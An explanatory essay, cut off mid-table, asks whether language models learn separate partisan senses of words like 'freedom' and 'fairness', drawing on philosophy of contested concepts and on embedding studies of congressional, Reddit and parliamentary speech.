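# Do language models encode separate partisan senses of contested political words?

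## What it would mean for a word to have a partisan sense

A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of human writing to predict the next word of a text. Much of the political writing it learns from is by Americans who use the same words but disagree about how to apply them. Liberals and conservatives both praise fairness and freedom, but they often bring the words up in different settings and draw different conclusions from them. Political words whose correct application is disputed between the sides in this way are called *contested words*. A model trained on text from both sides could learn two meanings for "freedom", one meaning and some record of who is speaking, or something less clear-cut. Researchers who look for a concept such as fairness inside a model need to know which, because otherwise they cannot say whether there is a single concept to find.

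Suppose a Democrat says, "Nobody has freedom when a hospital bill can cost them their home," and a Republican says, "Nobody has freedom when the government can take a third of their pay." What differs between the two statements?

### Word choice, topic, attitude and meaning

People can use different words for the same thing. Americans who say "estate tax" and Americans who say "death tax" are talking about the same tax. The choice of phrase may be deliberate and may well influence listeners, but it doesn't give any word a second meaning. The two sentences about freedom differ from this case because both speakers chose the same word.

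The two examples differ in topic, since one is about medical debt and the other about taxation. But a word can be used about different topics without changing its meaning, as when a butcher and a boxing coach talk about "weight". If Democrats mostly said "freedom" when discussing health care and Republicans mostly said it when discussing taxes, that alone would not show that the word has separate partisan senses.

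Speakers who use a word in the same sense can still differ in their attitude to what it names. Two economists could agree on what capitalism is (private ownership of firms, production for profit, market prices) and on which countries have it, while one admires it and the other hates it. This kind of difference is less likely with freedom, because both speakers are in favour of it.

A *sense* is one of the distinct meanings a word can have, as "bank" has a river sense and a money sense. A *partisan sense* is one that belongs to the usage of one political side and not the other. A rough test for one is to tell a Democrat and a Republican the size of a patient's hospital bill, the patient's income and the tax rate, and ask both whether the patient is free. If the Democrat says no, the Republican says "poor, but free", and they split the same way over many such cases, neither a difference of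 topic nor ignorance of the facts can explain the disagreement. They may still either have different senses of "free" or mean the same thing by it and hold different views about that thing.

### One concept or several

Linguists distinguish between homonymy and polysemy when a word has more than one sense. In homonymy, today's speakers see no connection between the senses, as with "bank". In polysemy, the senses are related, as when "paper" means a material, a newspaper or a scholarly article. Partisan senses, if they exist, are surely a case of polysemy, because the partisan senses of a word like "freedom" would be related. *The Changing Meanings of Political Terms and Their Reflection in Dictionaries* (2024) proposes this for "fascist" and "liberal". It argues that when a political term has developed stable and even opposite meanings, dictionaries should list them under the heading of "ideological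 polysemy".

"Liberal" is an easy case, though. To most Americans a liberal is someone left of centre, while in much of Europe a liberal is someone who favours free markets. Two people who are arguing because they use the word differently will usually stop once this is explained, but a Democrat and a Republican will go on arguing about fair taxation even after learning that they apply "fair" to different tax schedules.

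The philosopher Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, observed that people keep disputing the proper use of "democracy" even after they are shown that the word serves different purposes for different parties. Each side maintains that its own use is the proper one, and each has respectable arguments. Gallie called a concept essentially contested when its proper use inevitably involves endless disputes among its users about what that use is.

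His model was an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for height, swerve or spin. There are no points and no judges. The champions are whoever plays the game best, and every team's supporters say that theirs does. From this example Gallie drew five defining conditions:

- The word expresses approval of some achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
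- People can rank those parts differently without talking nonsense.
- Changing circumstances can alter what counts as a good performance, in ways nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others contest its use, and has at least some grasp of their criteria.

A critic can accept all five conditions and still say that the fast bowlers and the straight bowlers are playing two different games under one name. Someone who argues that political words have partisan senses is making the same kind of objection. Gallie thought the objection was fair and added two more conditions to meet it. All sides must trace their use back to an exemplar whose authority they all accept, such as an original team whose style each of them claims to carry on. It must also be plausible that their competition keeps the original achievement alive or improves on it. For democracy, his exemplar was a long tradition of revolts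 and reforms against inequality. American freedom seems like a reasonable candidate too, since both parties readily claim the Declaration of Independence.

Gallie comes closest to discussing fairness in his remarks on social justice. He found two descriptions of it in popular use: that people should receive what their merit has earned them, and that everyone who cooperates should be assured the necessities of a worthwhile life. He labelled the merit version "liberal" and the cooperative version "socialist". An American today would more likely call the merit version conservative, which somewhat supports the dictionary-makers. But Gallie also thought that both versions appear in any morality worth the name. Parents, for example, sometimes encourage their children to show what they can do and sometimes to help the family. If he is right, a conservative who objects to equal shares in the tax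 code still understands fairness as sharing and uses it at home, so it would be odd to say that the conservative's vocabulary lacks that sense.

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, supplied the usual vocabulary for this by distinguishing a *concept* from a *conception*, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. People who disagree about justice can still agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. This is the concept they share, but each side uses its own principles to decide what counts as "arbitrary" and "proper". A conception is one side's account of a shared concept, such as fairness as equal shares or fairness as reward for effort. Rawls said that the distinction settles no important questions.

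Ronald Dworkin applied the same distinction to American law. In The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that the wording of the constitutional guarantee of "equal protection of the laws" does not settle whether segregated schools are lawful, so a court has to judge. He gave the example of a father who tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. The father has some cases in mind, but if his children later persuade him that something he had never thought of is unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along. So he meant more by "unfair" than the list of things he would have called unfair when he spoke, which makes it hard to infer a word's meaning directly from a record of its use.

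For freedom, someone has tried to write the shared concept down. Isaiah Berlin had argued in 1958 that there are two concepts of liberty: negative liberty, the absence of interference by others, and positive liberty, control over one's own life. MacCallum, in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, replied that freedom is always one relation with three places:

X is free from Y to do or become Z.

In this scheme X is an agent, Y is a constraint and Z is an action or condition. In the Democrat's sentence, X is a patient, Y is a ruinous bill and Z is keeping a home. In the Republican's, X is a worker, Y is a tax collector and Z is spending one's own wages. The formula fits both sentences, and the disagreement is about what can count as Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), many theorists of negative liberty count only obstacles that other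 people create, so someone trapped indoors by a snowdrift is unable to leave but not unfree to leave. By that rule, the Republican can say that illness and poverty are misfortunes and that taxation is interference. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that lack of money also exposes people to interference by others. In the encyclopedia's illustration, if I have no money and try to walk out of a shop with a jacket, the shopkeeper or the police will stop me. Cohen accepts the Republican's rule here and disputes how it applies, which he could hardly do if the two of them used the word in separate senses.

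Berlin disagreed, arguing in a response quoted by The Open University that some important cases of freedom do not fit the three-place form. A man struggling against his chains may want only to be rid of them, with no particular Z in mind.

*Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction* (Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka, 2026) similarly compares six conceptions of justice by asking on what basis people are owed goods, who is owed them, and which goods they are owed. Capitalism and socialism, taken as conceptions of justice, agree on the recipients (individuals, typically within one society) and the goods (material ones), but capitalism distributes them by achievement and socialism by need. On this analysis, two conceptions can be alike in most respects and differ in one, unlike the two senses of "bank", which are unrelated.

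A weak point in this account is that the shared core is hard to state. Sterba, in *Recent Work on Alternative Conceptions of Justice*, writes that everyone agrees that justice is giving people what they deserve. Rawls's core doesn't mention desert, and he denies that anyone deserves their natural talents or the social position they were born into. If philosophers cannot agree on what the parties have in common, it may be less than they suppose.

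### Arguing over how to use the word

The most popular argument for a shared meaning is that Democrats and Republicans disagree about freedom. If each meant something different by the word, they would be talking past each other rather than disagreeing, so they must mean the same thing.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reject the inference. Their example is a sports radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both callers know how fast he ran and which races he won. Even with all the facts, one consistently applies "athlete" to animals and the other never does, which Plunkett and Sundell count as good initial evidence that the two mean different things by the word. If so, each says something true in his own sense. They still disagree, because each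 is also promoting his own use of "athlete", and calling something an athlete honours it. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, a dispute in which speakers use a word in competing ways and argue, mostly without saying so, over how people ought to use it.

Suppose one speaker says that waterboarding is torture, following the United Nations, which defines torture as the infliction of severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. Another says it is not torture, following a definition the US Justice Department formerly used, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. Because the definitions differ, both statements can be true. Yet a great deal depends on which definition a government adopts.

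Plunkett and Sundell extend the point to moral terms. Suppose Bob comes from a planet where "morally right" means "producing the most happiness overall", and Chris comes from one where it means "in accord with Kant's categorical imperative". Bob says that a kind lie is often right, and Chris says that it never is. They mean different things by "right", but they still have a real disagreement about which concept should guide people's lives.

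So the heat of American arguments about freedom is not evidence for or against the parties sharing a meaning. Plunkett and Sundell call their analysis a strong candidate wherever people use evaluative words, but they do not insist on it for any particular domain. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, grants that some value disputes are negotiations over a word, but he separates a core meaning, the shared minimum that lets speakers coordinate, from a second kind of meaning over which they can differ. His proposal is a compromise between one meaning and two, and something like it will come up again with language models.

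Gallie would treat the quarrel over freedom as a dispute about one contested concept, while Plunkett and Sundell could treat it as a dispute about which of two concepts the word should express. A transcript of the quarrel would read the same in either case, so evidence has to come from larger patterns of usage or from inside a system that has learned that usage.

### How researchers measure meaning

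Computer methods for studying word meaning mostly rest on an old idea in linguistics, that words with similar meanings appear near similar words. "Tea" and "coffee" both turn up near "cup", "hot" and "drink". From a large body of text, a program can learn a list of numbers for each word, called a *vector*, so that words with similar neighbours have similar vectors. A *static embedding* gives each word a single vector, typically of a few hundred numbers. To compare political sides, researchers can learn one vector for "freedom" from Democratic text and another from Republican text, making sure the two share a coordinate system.

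Two numbers are enough to see how the comparison works. Say that in a sample of Democratic speeches "freedom" occurs 12 times near "voting" and 5 times near "market", and that in Republican speeches the counts are 5 and 12. The vectors are D = (12, 5) and R = (5, 12). *Cosine similarity* measures how far two vectors point the same way. Multiply the matching numbers and add them up, then divide by the product of the two lengths:

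- D · R = 12 × 5 + 5 × 12 = 120
- length of D = √(12² + 5²) = 13, and the length of R is also 13
- cosine similarity = 120 / (13 × 13) ≈ 0.71

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. *Semantic divergence* is one minus the cosine similarity between two groups' vectors for the same word, here about 0.29. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result. If Democrats said "freedom" twice as often near the same topics, D would be (24, 10) and the similarity would still be 0.71. In this toy case, the divergence of 0.29 doesn't show whether the parties mean different things by "freedom", because the vectors only count neighbouring topics. Real embeddings are subtler than raw counts, but they are learned from the same kind of evidence.

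Researchers can measure attitude separately with a *semantic axis*, a direction between two opposed meanings, such as good and bad. They build the axis from the vectors of words at each pole. A word's position along it gives an estimate of how favourably the word is used in a body of text.

A static embedding gives "bank" one vector for both of its senses, but a language model can give it different vectors in different contexts. The model turns each word (or piece of a word) into a starting vector and then passes it through a stack of processing steps, often several dozen, called *layers*. Each layer recomputes the vector using the vectors of other words in the passage. A word's vector at a given layer is its *activation*, and it usually has thousands of numbers. The activation for "bank" after "we fished from the" differs from the one after "she borrowed from the". In most current chat models,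 only earlier words can contribute, so the activation for "freedom" at the start of a speech cannot reflect what the speaker says about it later.

One way to find out what activations contain is to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from them. For an activation h, the probe computes a weighted sum, w · h + b, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the sum is high for, say, Republican speeches and low for Democratic ones. If the probe does well on speeches that were not in its training set, the activations contain information about party, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

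A *concept vector* is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. They commonly compute it by collecting contrasting examples, such as descriptions of fair and unfair treatment, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting one average from the other. *Steering* adds a multiple of this vector v to the activation h while the model generates text, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the output shifts towards fairness, the direction has some causal influence on what the model writes, which a probe alone cannot establish. An easier way to change the output is a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a conservative voter from Ohio.

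Probes and concept vectors require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for, but a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few *features* from a list of many thousands. People then try to interpret a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. An SAE might have one feature for loans and deposits and another for riversides, and in principle it could have two for fairness.

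### Four views

With these distinctions in place, there are four answers to what a model learns about a contested word from both sides' text:

- The word has two meanings, one for each political side, and the model represents them separately.
- The word has one meaning, and what varies between the sides is the topics they use it for and the attitudes they express with it.
- The word has one meaning, and the model keeps a separate marker of which side is speaking.
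- The word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and those relations shift with the political viewpoint that the model adopts.

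## The case that parties mean different things by the same word

Most of the support for the idea that a contested word has a different meaning for each party comes from what the two sides have written or said. Words with different neighbours tend to differ in meaning. Democrats and Republicans surround the same political words with different neighbours, so they probably mean different things by them. A language model learns from those neighbours, so it would probably learn both meanings.

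The evidence that the parties speak differently is very good. How much of it is evidence about meaning varies from study to study.

### Which phrases each party chooses

*Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) measures how differently the two parties spoke in Congress from 1873 to 2016. Its data contain about 508,000 distinct two-word phrases, which 7,732 speakers used a total of 287 million times. It defines partisanship as how easily an observer could tell a speaker's party from a single phrase. The observer knows how often each party uses every phrase and initially considers the two parties equally likely.

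Suppose there were only two phrases, both for the tax on inheritances. Republicans say "death tax" 60% of the time and "estate tax" 40% of the time, while for Democrats the figures are 20% and 80%. An observer who hears "death tax" gives a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 that the speaker is a Republican. One who hears "estate tax" gives a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.67 that the speaker is a Democrat. Partisanship is the probability that the observer gives to the speaker's true party, averaged over everything that speakers of both parties might say:

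- ρ(j) = R(j) / (R(j) + D(j))
- partisanship = ½ Σ R(j) ρ(j) + ½ Σ D(j) (1 − ρ(j))

Here R(j) and D(j) are the shares of phrase j in Republican and Democratic speech, and ρ(j) is the probability that the speaker is Republican, given that phrase. In the example the answer is about 0.58. It would be 0.5 if the parties spoke identically and 1 if they had no phrases in common.

A single phrase reveals little about a speaker's party, so Gentzkow and colleagues also calculated the figure for a one-minute speech, which contains about 33 phrases once they have dropped procedural and very common words. An observer would have assigned the speaker's true party a probability of 54% in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09. The turning point was the 1994 election, when the Republicans under Newt Gingrich won the House with a platform called the Contract with America. They had prepared for it by testing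 wording on focus groups, with help from the consultant Frank Luntz. Gentzkow and colleagues think this new attention to wording is a likely cause of the rise, but they don't claim to have proved it.

The long flat period before 1990 shows up only after a statistical correction. Members of Congress can choose from half a million phrases, and many of these come up only a handful of times. If one member says a phrase once and nobody else ever says it, the phrase looks perfectly partisan. Thousands of such accidents inflate a simple estimate of the difference between the parties. To measure this error, Gentzkow and colleagues assigned parties to speakers at random, which makes the true partisanship exactly 0.5. The simple estimate still came out far above 0.5, and it rose and fell over the decades much as the estimate from the real data did. Without the correction, speech in the distant past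 wrongly appears more partisan than speech today.

They corrected for this in two ways. One method scores each speaker's phrases using only what other speakers said, so that a member's own verbal habits can't count as evidence about the party. The other, which they prefer, penalises every party difference in the model, so that a phrase gets a party lean only when the data support it well. With either correction, the estimate from the randomised data is close to 0.5. Comparisons of word vectors have the same problem, because two vectors learned from small samples will differ by chance even if the speakers used the word in the same way.

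Gentzkow and colleagues sorted phrases into 22 topics, such as taxes, crime and immigration, to check whether the rise came only from the parties raising different subjects. Most of the rise came from the phrases the parties used within a topic, and much less from their choice of topic. It was also concentrated in a small minority of very partisan phrases.

They also compared speech with votes and found that in the late nineteenth century the parties' votes differed about as much as they do today, although an observer could hardly have told the parties apart by their phrases. So parties can disagree deeply while using almost the same vocabulary.

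The method counts speakers' choices between phrases such as "death tax" and "estate tax", so it does not measure what a shared word means. "Freedom" appears in the lists of the most partisan phrases. In 1987–88, Republicans said "freedom fighter" at an estimated rate of 36 times per 100,000 phrases, and Democrats 8 times. In 2015–16, the rates for "religious freedom" were 34 and 4. But a Democrat who rarely says "religious freedom" may mean the same thing by it as a Republican who says it often. The lists that Gentzkow and colleagues print include no phrases containing "fairness", "justice" or "capitalism".

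### Tagging a word by party

The easiest way to get comparable vectors for the two sides' uses of a word is to tag each use by side. For example, a researcher can replace "economy" with "economy_c" in Hillary Clinton's speeches and with "economy_t" in Donald Trump's, then train a single embedding on all the speeches together. Training treats the tagged forms as unrelated words, but the ordinary words around them, such as "grow" or "weak", keep one vector each, which puts both tagged words in a common coordinate system. If both candidates used "economy" in the same way, its two vectors should end up close together.

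The psychologist Ping Li and two graduate students, Benjamin Schloss and Jake Follmer, used this method to compare 136 politically charged words in presidential primary debates from 1999 to 2016 (Penn State, *Drifting word meanings may be creating two different political languages*, 2017). The parties' vectors for these words differed and moved further apart over the years. Clinton tended to associate "education" with women and family. Trump applied "deal" to almost anything, including family and education.

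The second example is a reason for caution, because Trump's fondness for "deal" is better described as his own habit than as a Republican sense of the word. A party has only a few candidates on stage in any election year, so one talkative candidate can shift the whole party's vector towards his own way of speaking.

Li, Schloss and Follmer also ran an experiment that did not depend on politicians. They recruited 324 people online, about half leaning towards each party, and asked them to arrange 50 political words so that words with similar meanings were close together. For each word, they then trained a decision tree (a short sequence of yes-or-no questions) to predict people's party from how far they had placed that word from the other 49. The trees did better than chance for 43 of the 50 words. The tree for "police" did best, predicting the right party for 83% of people. That figure is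 somewhat inflated because the team tried trees of several sizes and kept the best score for each word. Even so, the experiment shows that ordinary voters, whose answers were not shaped by speechwriters or focus groups, differ in how they connect political words.

But if the test measures meaning, it is strange that "police" came first. Democrats and Republicans agree almost perfectly about who is a police officer. They associate different things with the police, though, and the sorting task would pick up those associations whether or not they were part of the word's meaning. The study of debates included "justice" among its charged words, but Penn State's account gives no separate result for it.

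### Fifteen years of political Reddit

*When Words Divide* (Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich, 2026), the largest recent study, applies the same kind of tagging to ordinary people's writing. It uses posts and comments from 2008 to 2023 on four political Reddit forums, two left-leaning (r/democrats and r/liberal) and two right-leaning (r/conservative and r/republican). The collection contains about 4.8 million texts and 86 million words, with roughly ten times as much from the right as from the left.

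They looked for words that were much more common in these forums than in neutral text, and checked about a thousand candidates by hand. This left 850 political words, including "election", "healthcare", "immigrants" and "economy". They divided the years into 11 periods and tagged every occurrence of the 850 words with an R or a D. For each period they trained word2vec, a widely used embedding program, on the left's and right's text together. Then they measured how much the two versions of each word differed in meaning.

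The program looked at only two words on either side of each word, which favours interpreting the results in terms of meaning. Embeddings with such a narrow window tend to group words that could replace each other in a sentence, like "car" and "truck", whereas wide windows tend to group words that share a subject, like "car" and "motorway". Yitzchak and colleagues chose the narrow window because it agreed best with people's ratings of how similar words are, although the correlation was moderate (about 0.42).

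Over the whole period, "wars" had a low divergence of 0.14, and both sides' nearest neighbours for it were mostly foreign conflicts such as Iraq. "Reparations" came out at 0.35, "lockdown" at 0.37 and "radicals" at 0.42. For "radicals", the neighbours included:

- on the right: extremists, lunatics, marxists, anarchists, progressives, leftists, communists
- on the left: reactionaries, agitators, islamist, antigovernment, populists, anarchists, neoliberals

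This is among the best examples of a partisan sense in the embedding studies. Both lists are full of insults, so the two sides seem to agree that radicals are dangerous or unhinged, but they differ about who the radicals are. There is a fair chance that they would disagree about whether the same progressive senator or the same anti-government militia is radical. The rough test given earlier for a partisan sense was disagreement of this kind over many cases. Such disagreement could mean that the two sides have different senses of "radical", or that they share one sense (someone far outside reasonable politics) and have different opinions about where reasonable politics ends.

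"Lockdown" is a less convincing example. The right's neighbours include "mandates", "curfews" and "draconian", and the left's include "distancing", "precautions" and "hospitalizations". But both sides knew what a lockdown was and disagreed about whether it was worth it.

After 2017, the neighbours of "poverty" on the right included "fatherlessness", "wedlock" and "singleparenthood", while those on the left included "inequality", "stagnation" and "underemployed". The two sides seem to have rival explanations for why people are poor, yet the divergence was only 0.17, not much higher than for "wars". So the divergence is not a very good guide to how deeply the sides disagree about an issue.

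The main result of Yitzchak and colleagues concerns change over time. For each word they tested whether its divergence tended to rise or fall across the 11 periods:

| Result | Number of words |
|---|---|
| Divergence rose | 119 |
| Divergence fell | 5 |
| No significant trend | 566 |
| Too rare in some period to test | 166 |

(These published counts add up to 856, slightly more than the 850 words on the list.)

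With 690 words tested at the usual 5% level, chance alone should produce about 17 rising words and 17 falling ones. The 119 rising words are far too many to be luck, though the words are not independent of one another. The 5 falling words are fewer than chance would produce. Some general influence seems to have increased the divergence of political words, including many whose own trend was too weak to count as significant.

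Political polarisation is the obvious explanation for the rise in divergence, but some of the rise could come from the growing amount of text. The forums produced only about 335,000 words in the four years to 2011, compared with more than 22 million in 2020 alone. Word2vec vectors trained on very little text can stay bunched together because training has hardly begun to separate them, and they spread out as the text grows. Gentzkow and colleagues dealt with a similar worry by shuffling the party labels. The same check would work here, by repeating the analysis with posts assigned to sides at random to see whether the divergence still rises. Yitzchak and colleagues do not report such a test.

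The tagging probably also raises the divergence somewhat. All 850 words carry tags, so "taxes_R" can appear next to "freedom_R" but never next to "freedom_D". Even if both sides used the two words identically, the words would still have partly different neighbours on each side. This affects the level of divergence more than its trend.

A further analysis by Yitzchak and colleagues counts somewhat against the idea that growth in the volume of text explains all of the rise in divergence. They grouped 563 of the words into 37 clusters of related words and averaged the divergence within each. Divergence rose significantly in eight clusters and fell significantly in none. The eight included guns, crime and law enforcement, LGBTQ+ and gender issues, and political ideologies. These are roughly the topics where divergence should rise if polarisation were changing how people use words. Words for government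 titles and roles, such as "senator" and "mayor", stayed fairly stable, although the volume of text had grown for them too.

There is some evidence that the two sides' uses of "capitalism" have been moving apart, but only from an average over 20 words in the political ideologies cluster, which also includes "socialist", "conservative" and "liberal". The study does not discuss fairness, freedom or justice.

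### Comparing vectors trained apart

Tagging requires the researcher to decide in advance which words to split. The alternative is to train a complete embedding on each side's text and compare the two afterwards. But training orients each embedding's axes arbitrarily, so the researcher must align the embeddings before comparing the positions of words.

Azarbonyad, Arkut and colleagues (2017), in *Words are Malleable*, compared the parties' use of words in 640,184 speeches from the British Parliament of the Thatcher years. They trained one embedding on Labour speeches and another on Conservative ones. They assumed that 813 very common words, mostly function words like "the", mean the same to everybody, and used them to fit a matrix W that maps their Labour vectors as close as possible to their Conservative ones. If another word's two vectors are still far apart after this mapping, the parties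 use that word differently.

Their first measure maps a word's vector from one party's embedding to the other's and back, then compares the result with the original. It is less informative than it sounds because it never uses the other party's vector for that word, which may be why it ranked "gas", "oil" and "north" among the least stable words in British politics. A better measure compares the word's nearest neighbours in the two embeddings, and the best in their tests combined neighbours with the mapping. The combined measure ranked "inequality", "private enterprise" and "democratic" among the least stable words, and "Tuesday", "Thursday", "about" and "nothing" among the most stable.

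The main example is "democracy". From 1983 to 1990, the Conservatives consistently linked the word mostly to unity, while Labour consistently linked it to freedom and social justice. This looks much more like lasting partisan usage than a response to the news of a particular year.

As a test, Azarbonyad and colleagues chose 24 words central to the controversies of the period, including "fairness" and "justice". They ranked the roughly 50,000 words that the parties shared from least to most stable, and the 24 had an average rank of 462, which is in about the top 1% for instability. However, the study doesn't discuss "fairness" or "justice" individually.

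They also showed four political scientists the words that each party associated with each of the 24 terms, without saying which list belonged to which party. The experts matched the lists to the parties correctly 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. All four got "homosexuality" wrong. Labour's list included the phrase "promoting homosexuality", which could be read as support for gay rights, but the same words were in a 1988 Conservative law that forbade local authorities to promote it. A list of associated words doesn't show whether the speaker supported or opposed what was being discussed.

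The method also picks up some other words whose different senses are not partisan. "Noble" was unstable because more of the Conservatives were aristocrats, whom the rules of the House require other members to address as "noble Friend", while Labour members used the word for a quality of character. "Space" was unstable because Conservatives talked about space technology and Labour about living space. Any member of either party would have understood both senses of each word, but each party had more occasion to use one of them.

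Azarbonyad and colleagues found that abstract words were less stable between the parties than concrete ones (the correlation between concreteness and instability was −0.39). We would expect this if the parties mean different things by the same word, since people have more room to disagree about what "justice" means than about what "lettuce" means. Rare words were also less stable than common ones, with a correlation of −0.51 between frequency and instability. That could reflect real differences in meaning, but it could also be noise, because the program has fewer examples from which to learn a rare word's vector.

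### Embedding regression

Both methods need a lot of text, and neither comes with a natural way to say whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. The political scientists Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart (2023), in *Embedding Regression*, designed a method to solve both problems. To compare how the parties use "immigration" in Congress, it works as follows:

1. Start with an embedding that someone has already trained on a huge body of general text, so that every common word has a good vector.
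2. Find one occurrence of "immigration" in a speech and take the few words on either side of it.
3. Average the vectors of those surrounding words.
4. Multiply the average by a fixed matrix, estimated in advance, that turns an average of neighbours into a reasonable vector for the word they surround. The result is a vector for "immigration" as this speaker used it in this sentence.
5. Do the same for every other occurrence, and run a regression with these vectors as the outcome and the speaker's party as the explanatory variable.

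The regression equation is

y = b₀ + b₁R + e

where y is the vector for one occurrence, R is 1 for a Republican and 0 for a Democrat, and e is what party leaves unexplained. It is an ordinary regression except that y, b₀, b₁ and e are all vectors. With no other variables in the equation, b₀ is the average Democratic vector for "immigration" and b₁ is the difference between the Republican average and the Democratic one. The length of b₁ therefore measures how differently the parties use the word. Researchers can add the speaker's gender, the year or anything else they know, and see how much difference party makes with those held constant.

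Researchers can test whether b₁ is longer than expected by chance by shuffling the party labels among the speeches and running the regression again. The method's software, *conText*, does this 100 times by default, according to its documentation. If the real b₁ is longer than nearly all of the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for its length.

In one trial, the method detected a real difference of sense, using a single occurrence to tell the surname "Trump" apart from the ordinary word "trump". When Rodriguez and colleagues applied it to the Congressional Record for 2009 to 2016, "immigration" was among the words that Democrats and Republicans used most differently. Immigration is a policy area, not a value like fairness or freedom. The parties disagree strongly about how much immigration there should be and who should be allowed to come, but they have no obvious disagreement about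 what counts as immigration.

When Rodriguez and colleagues say that a word's meaning differs between groups, they use "meaning" in what they call a thin sense, which is the distribution of words that occur within a fixed distance of it. They leave it to the researcher to interpret the difference. A defender of partisan senses needs a thicker sense of meaning, one that settles which cases a word applies to.

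The lengths themselves also need care. The software's page on CRAN, the main archive of packages for the statistical language R, warns that the usual measures of distance between such vectors are biased, and the latest version includes a correction. The reason is easy to see for squared distance. Each coordinate of the estimated b₁ is its true value plus some random error. Positive and negative errors would cancel out in an average, but squaring makes them all positive, so that

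expected squared length of estimated b₁ = squared length of true b₁ + sum of the error variances

The variances of all 300 coordinates add up, and they are larger when the word is rare, so two parties that used a word identically would still appear to be some distance apart. The simple count of congressional phrases exaggerated partisanship for much the same reason. The shuffling test guards against mistaking this for a real difference, but ranking words by uncorrected distance tends to put rare words near the top.

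### Fairness and other moral words

Of these studies, only Kraft and Klemmensen's *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric* (2023) reports much about fairness. It begins with a remark by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt that everyone cares about fairness, but that on the left it often implies equality and on the right it means proportionality, the two conceptions already described. If Haidt is right, counting how often politicians say "fair" will not show what divides them.

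Haidt's theory sorts moral concerns into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In surveys, liberals put more weight on care and fairness, and conservatives put more on the other three. Kraft and Klemmensen looked for the same pattern in 349 speeches from the United States and Britain. State of the Union addresses and Queen's Speeches, which set out the British government's plans, were addressed to the whole nation. American convention speeches and British party leaders' conference speeches were mainly for supporters. Using a standard dictionary of moral words, Kraft and Klemmensen found that left-wing and right-wing politicians drew on the five groups to much the same extent and tended to use the same words within each group.

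They then examined the contexts in which each party used those words. They removed the moral word from each sentence that contained one and took a weighted average of the remaining words' vectors as a rough summary of the sentence's content. They compared sentences from different speeches by cosine similarity. If sentences with fairness words are more alike within a party than between parties, the parties are using those words in different contexts. An advantage of this method is that it accounts for variation among politicians within each party.

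The British parties differed most clearly in the fairness group, but the American speeches showed no clear party difference there. Only the loyalty group did, and the evidence for it was weak (significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%). The overall gap between the American parties did grow over time in both kinds of speech.

The American result for fairness changed when politicians wrote to their own supporters. Kraft and Klemmensen randomly sampled 1,000 email newsletters that US senators sent in 2020. Democrats and Republicans used fairness words about equally often, but they used all five groups of moral words in different contexts, and the gap was widest for fairness. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that American politicians use the language of fairness in two ways. But it concerns a whole family of words, and the method can't isolate the contribution of "fair"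 itself.

Kraft and Klemmensen suggest that the gap is wider in newsletters because politicians keep their moral language vague in front of a mixed audience and are more specific with people who already agree with them. This is plausible, but it fits slightly awkwardly with the view that each side has its own sense of "fair", because a senator who can adjust the word to the audience presumably understands both senses.

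They also ran embedding regression on their main speeches and found much stronger results, with significant differences between left and right for every group of moral words in every type of document. They argue that the regression exaggerates the gap because it doesn't compare the gap with the variation within each party. The two results may not conflict. With enough sentences, a test can detect a small difference between two averages even when politicians of the same party differ among themselves almost as much as they differ from their opponents. In that case, Democrats and Republicans would use "fair" differently on average, but most individual uses could have come from either party.

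The parties' speeches may be about different subjects, which would produce the same numbers in all these comparisons without any difference in meaning. To limit this problem, Kraft and Klemmensen analyzed American presidential and vice-presidential debates from 1960 to 2016, where both candidates have to answer the same questions. The contexts of the care words still differed somewhat, but again only at the 10% level. The evidence of a difference was too weak to count for loyalty, and there was almost none for authority. These results are much weaker than those from the newsletters, although there were also far fewer debates than newsletters.

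Kraft and Klemmensen's example from the 2016 debates shows what the remaining difference can look like. They took a sentence in which Hillary Clinton said that the wealthy should pay their fair share, and searched the debates for the most and least similar sentences containing the word "share". The two most similar were also Clinton's and were about tax (similarities of 0.90 and 0.83). The two least similar were Donald Trump's (0.54 and 0.47) and were about NATO countries that did not pay their fair share for defence. Kraft and Klemmensen present this as one moral term used in two contexts, and it is. But both candidates were accusing somebody of paying less than they owed, so "fair" seems to have the same sense in both.

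## The case that the difference lies in topic and attitude

People who doubt that contested words have partisan senses think most of the embedding results reflect differences in topic and attitude. They think Democrats and Republicans mean the same thing by "freedom", and that its vectors differ because the two sides discuss different subjects and feel differently about them. Similarly, Clinton used "fair share" when talking about taxes and Trump used it when talking about NATO. The contexts were far apart, but "fair" seemed to have the same sense in both.

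Everyone already accepts that the parties care about different issues and that many of their supporters dislike each other. If those two facts are enough to explain the distances between vectors, the distances give us no reason to believe in partisan senses as well.

### The same numbers from one meaning or two

Suppose that "freedom" occurs 100 times in a sample of Republican text and 100 times in a sample of Democratic text, near these topics:

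| | Guns | Taxes | Abortion | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican text | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Democratic text | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

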